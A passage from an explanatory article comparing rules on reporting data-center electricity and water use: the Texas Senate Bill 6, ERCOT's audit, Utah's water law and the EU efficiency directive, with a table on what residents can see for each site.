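Federal energy regulators have also approved a plan for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a registry of large loads, which is meant to keep the grid reliable. Nothing in the plan, as 商傳媒 describes it, would give residents a site's yearly use.

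### State laws and the Texas audit

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more on the state's main grid to tell the utility about their backup generators and any similar requests for power they have made elsewhere in the state. Disclosing the other requests helps planners avoid counting one project twice, but neither disclosure is a public report of electricity use.

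A large audit of data centers that the governor of Texas ordered in 2026 could reveal more. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, is now asking developers for permission to disclose their answers, according to KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). If a developer refuses, its answers may stay confidential, but a resident could still request them and have the state decide whether an exemption applies.

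Amazon has told Texas that it supports reporting water data. Besides total volume, it wants reports to include the share of water that isn't drinkable, the water used per unit of computing and the percentage of hours when cooling needs water. These are sensible additions, and the last would help a town estimate peak use. Amazon could show that its support is sincere by letting ERCOT release all its answers, which would take almost no extra work because it has already prepared them.

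Utah requires large data centers to report their water use to the state. If a city refuses to release the figures, residents can ask the state for them, though a company may still claim that its report contains confidential business information. The law will be of little help to people who live near Amazon's data centers, because the company's main American campuses are in other states.

### Why the European scheme doesn't help residents much

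The European Union already requires much of what Amazon's critics in America want. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report figures for each site every year to a European database, in some countries through a national authority. The figures include total electricity use, the share used by computing equipment, total water intake, drinking-water intake, renewable energy and reused waste heat.

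Amazon has large data centers in Ireland, Germany, Sweden and Spain, among other EU countries, so this scheme already covers it.

However, the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. The directive requires operators to make the information public except where the law protects business secrets, but the 2024 regulation keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential. A resident of Aragón, the dry Spanish region where Amazon is expanding, therefore can't look up a local site in the database. National or local authorities may hold other records that are easier to get, such as water permits.

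The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report, and to whom | Can the public see one site's figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal act | Utilities | Electricity sold to data centers, to the EIA | Only indirectly, where a utility has one data center customer |
| Proposed Form EIA-872 | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Energy use and equipment, to the EIA | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New customers of 75 MW or more | Backup generators and similar power requests, to the utility | The law doesn't provide for it |
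| Texas audit | Data center developers | Energy and water use, to the state | Possibly, if the developer agrees |
| Utah's water law | Large data centers | Water use, to the state | Possibly, unless a confidentiality claim succeeds |
| EU scheme | Data centers of 500 kW or more | Energy, water and waste heat, to an EU database | No |

The EU scheme requires more of Amazon than its pledge does, because it is compulsory and covers each site. The proposed American survey would do the same for energy if the EIA makes it mandatory. But both would give the site figures to governments, not residents. For someone in an American town with an Amazon data center, requesting the site's water bills is still the most promising way to get a figure.
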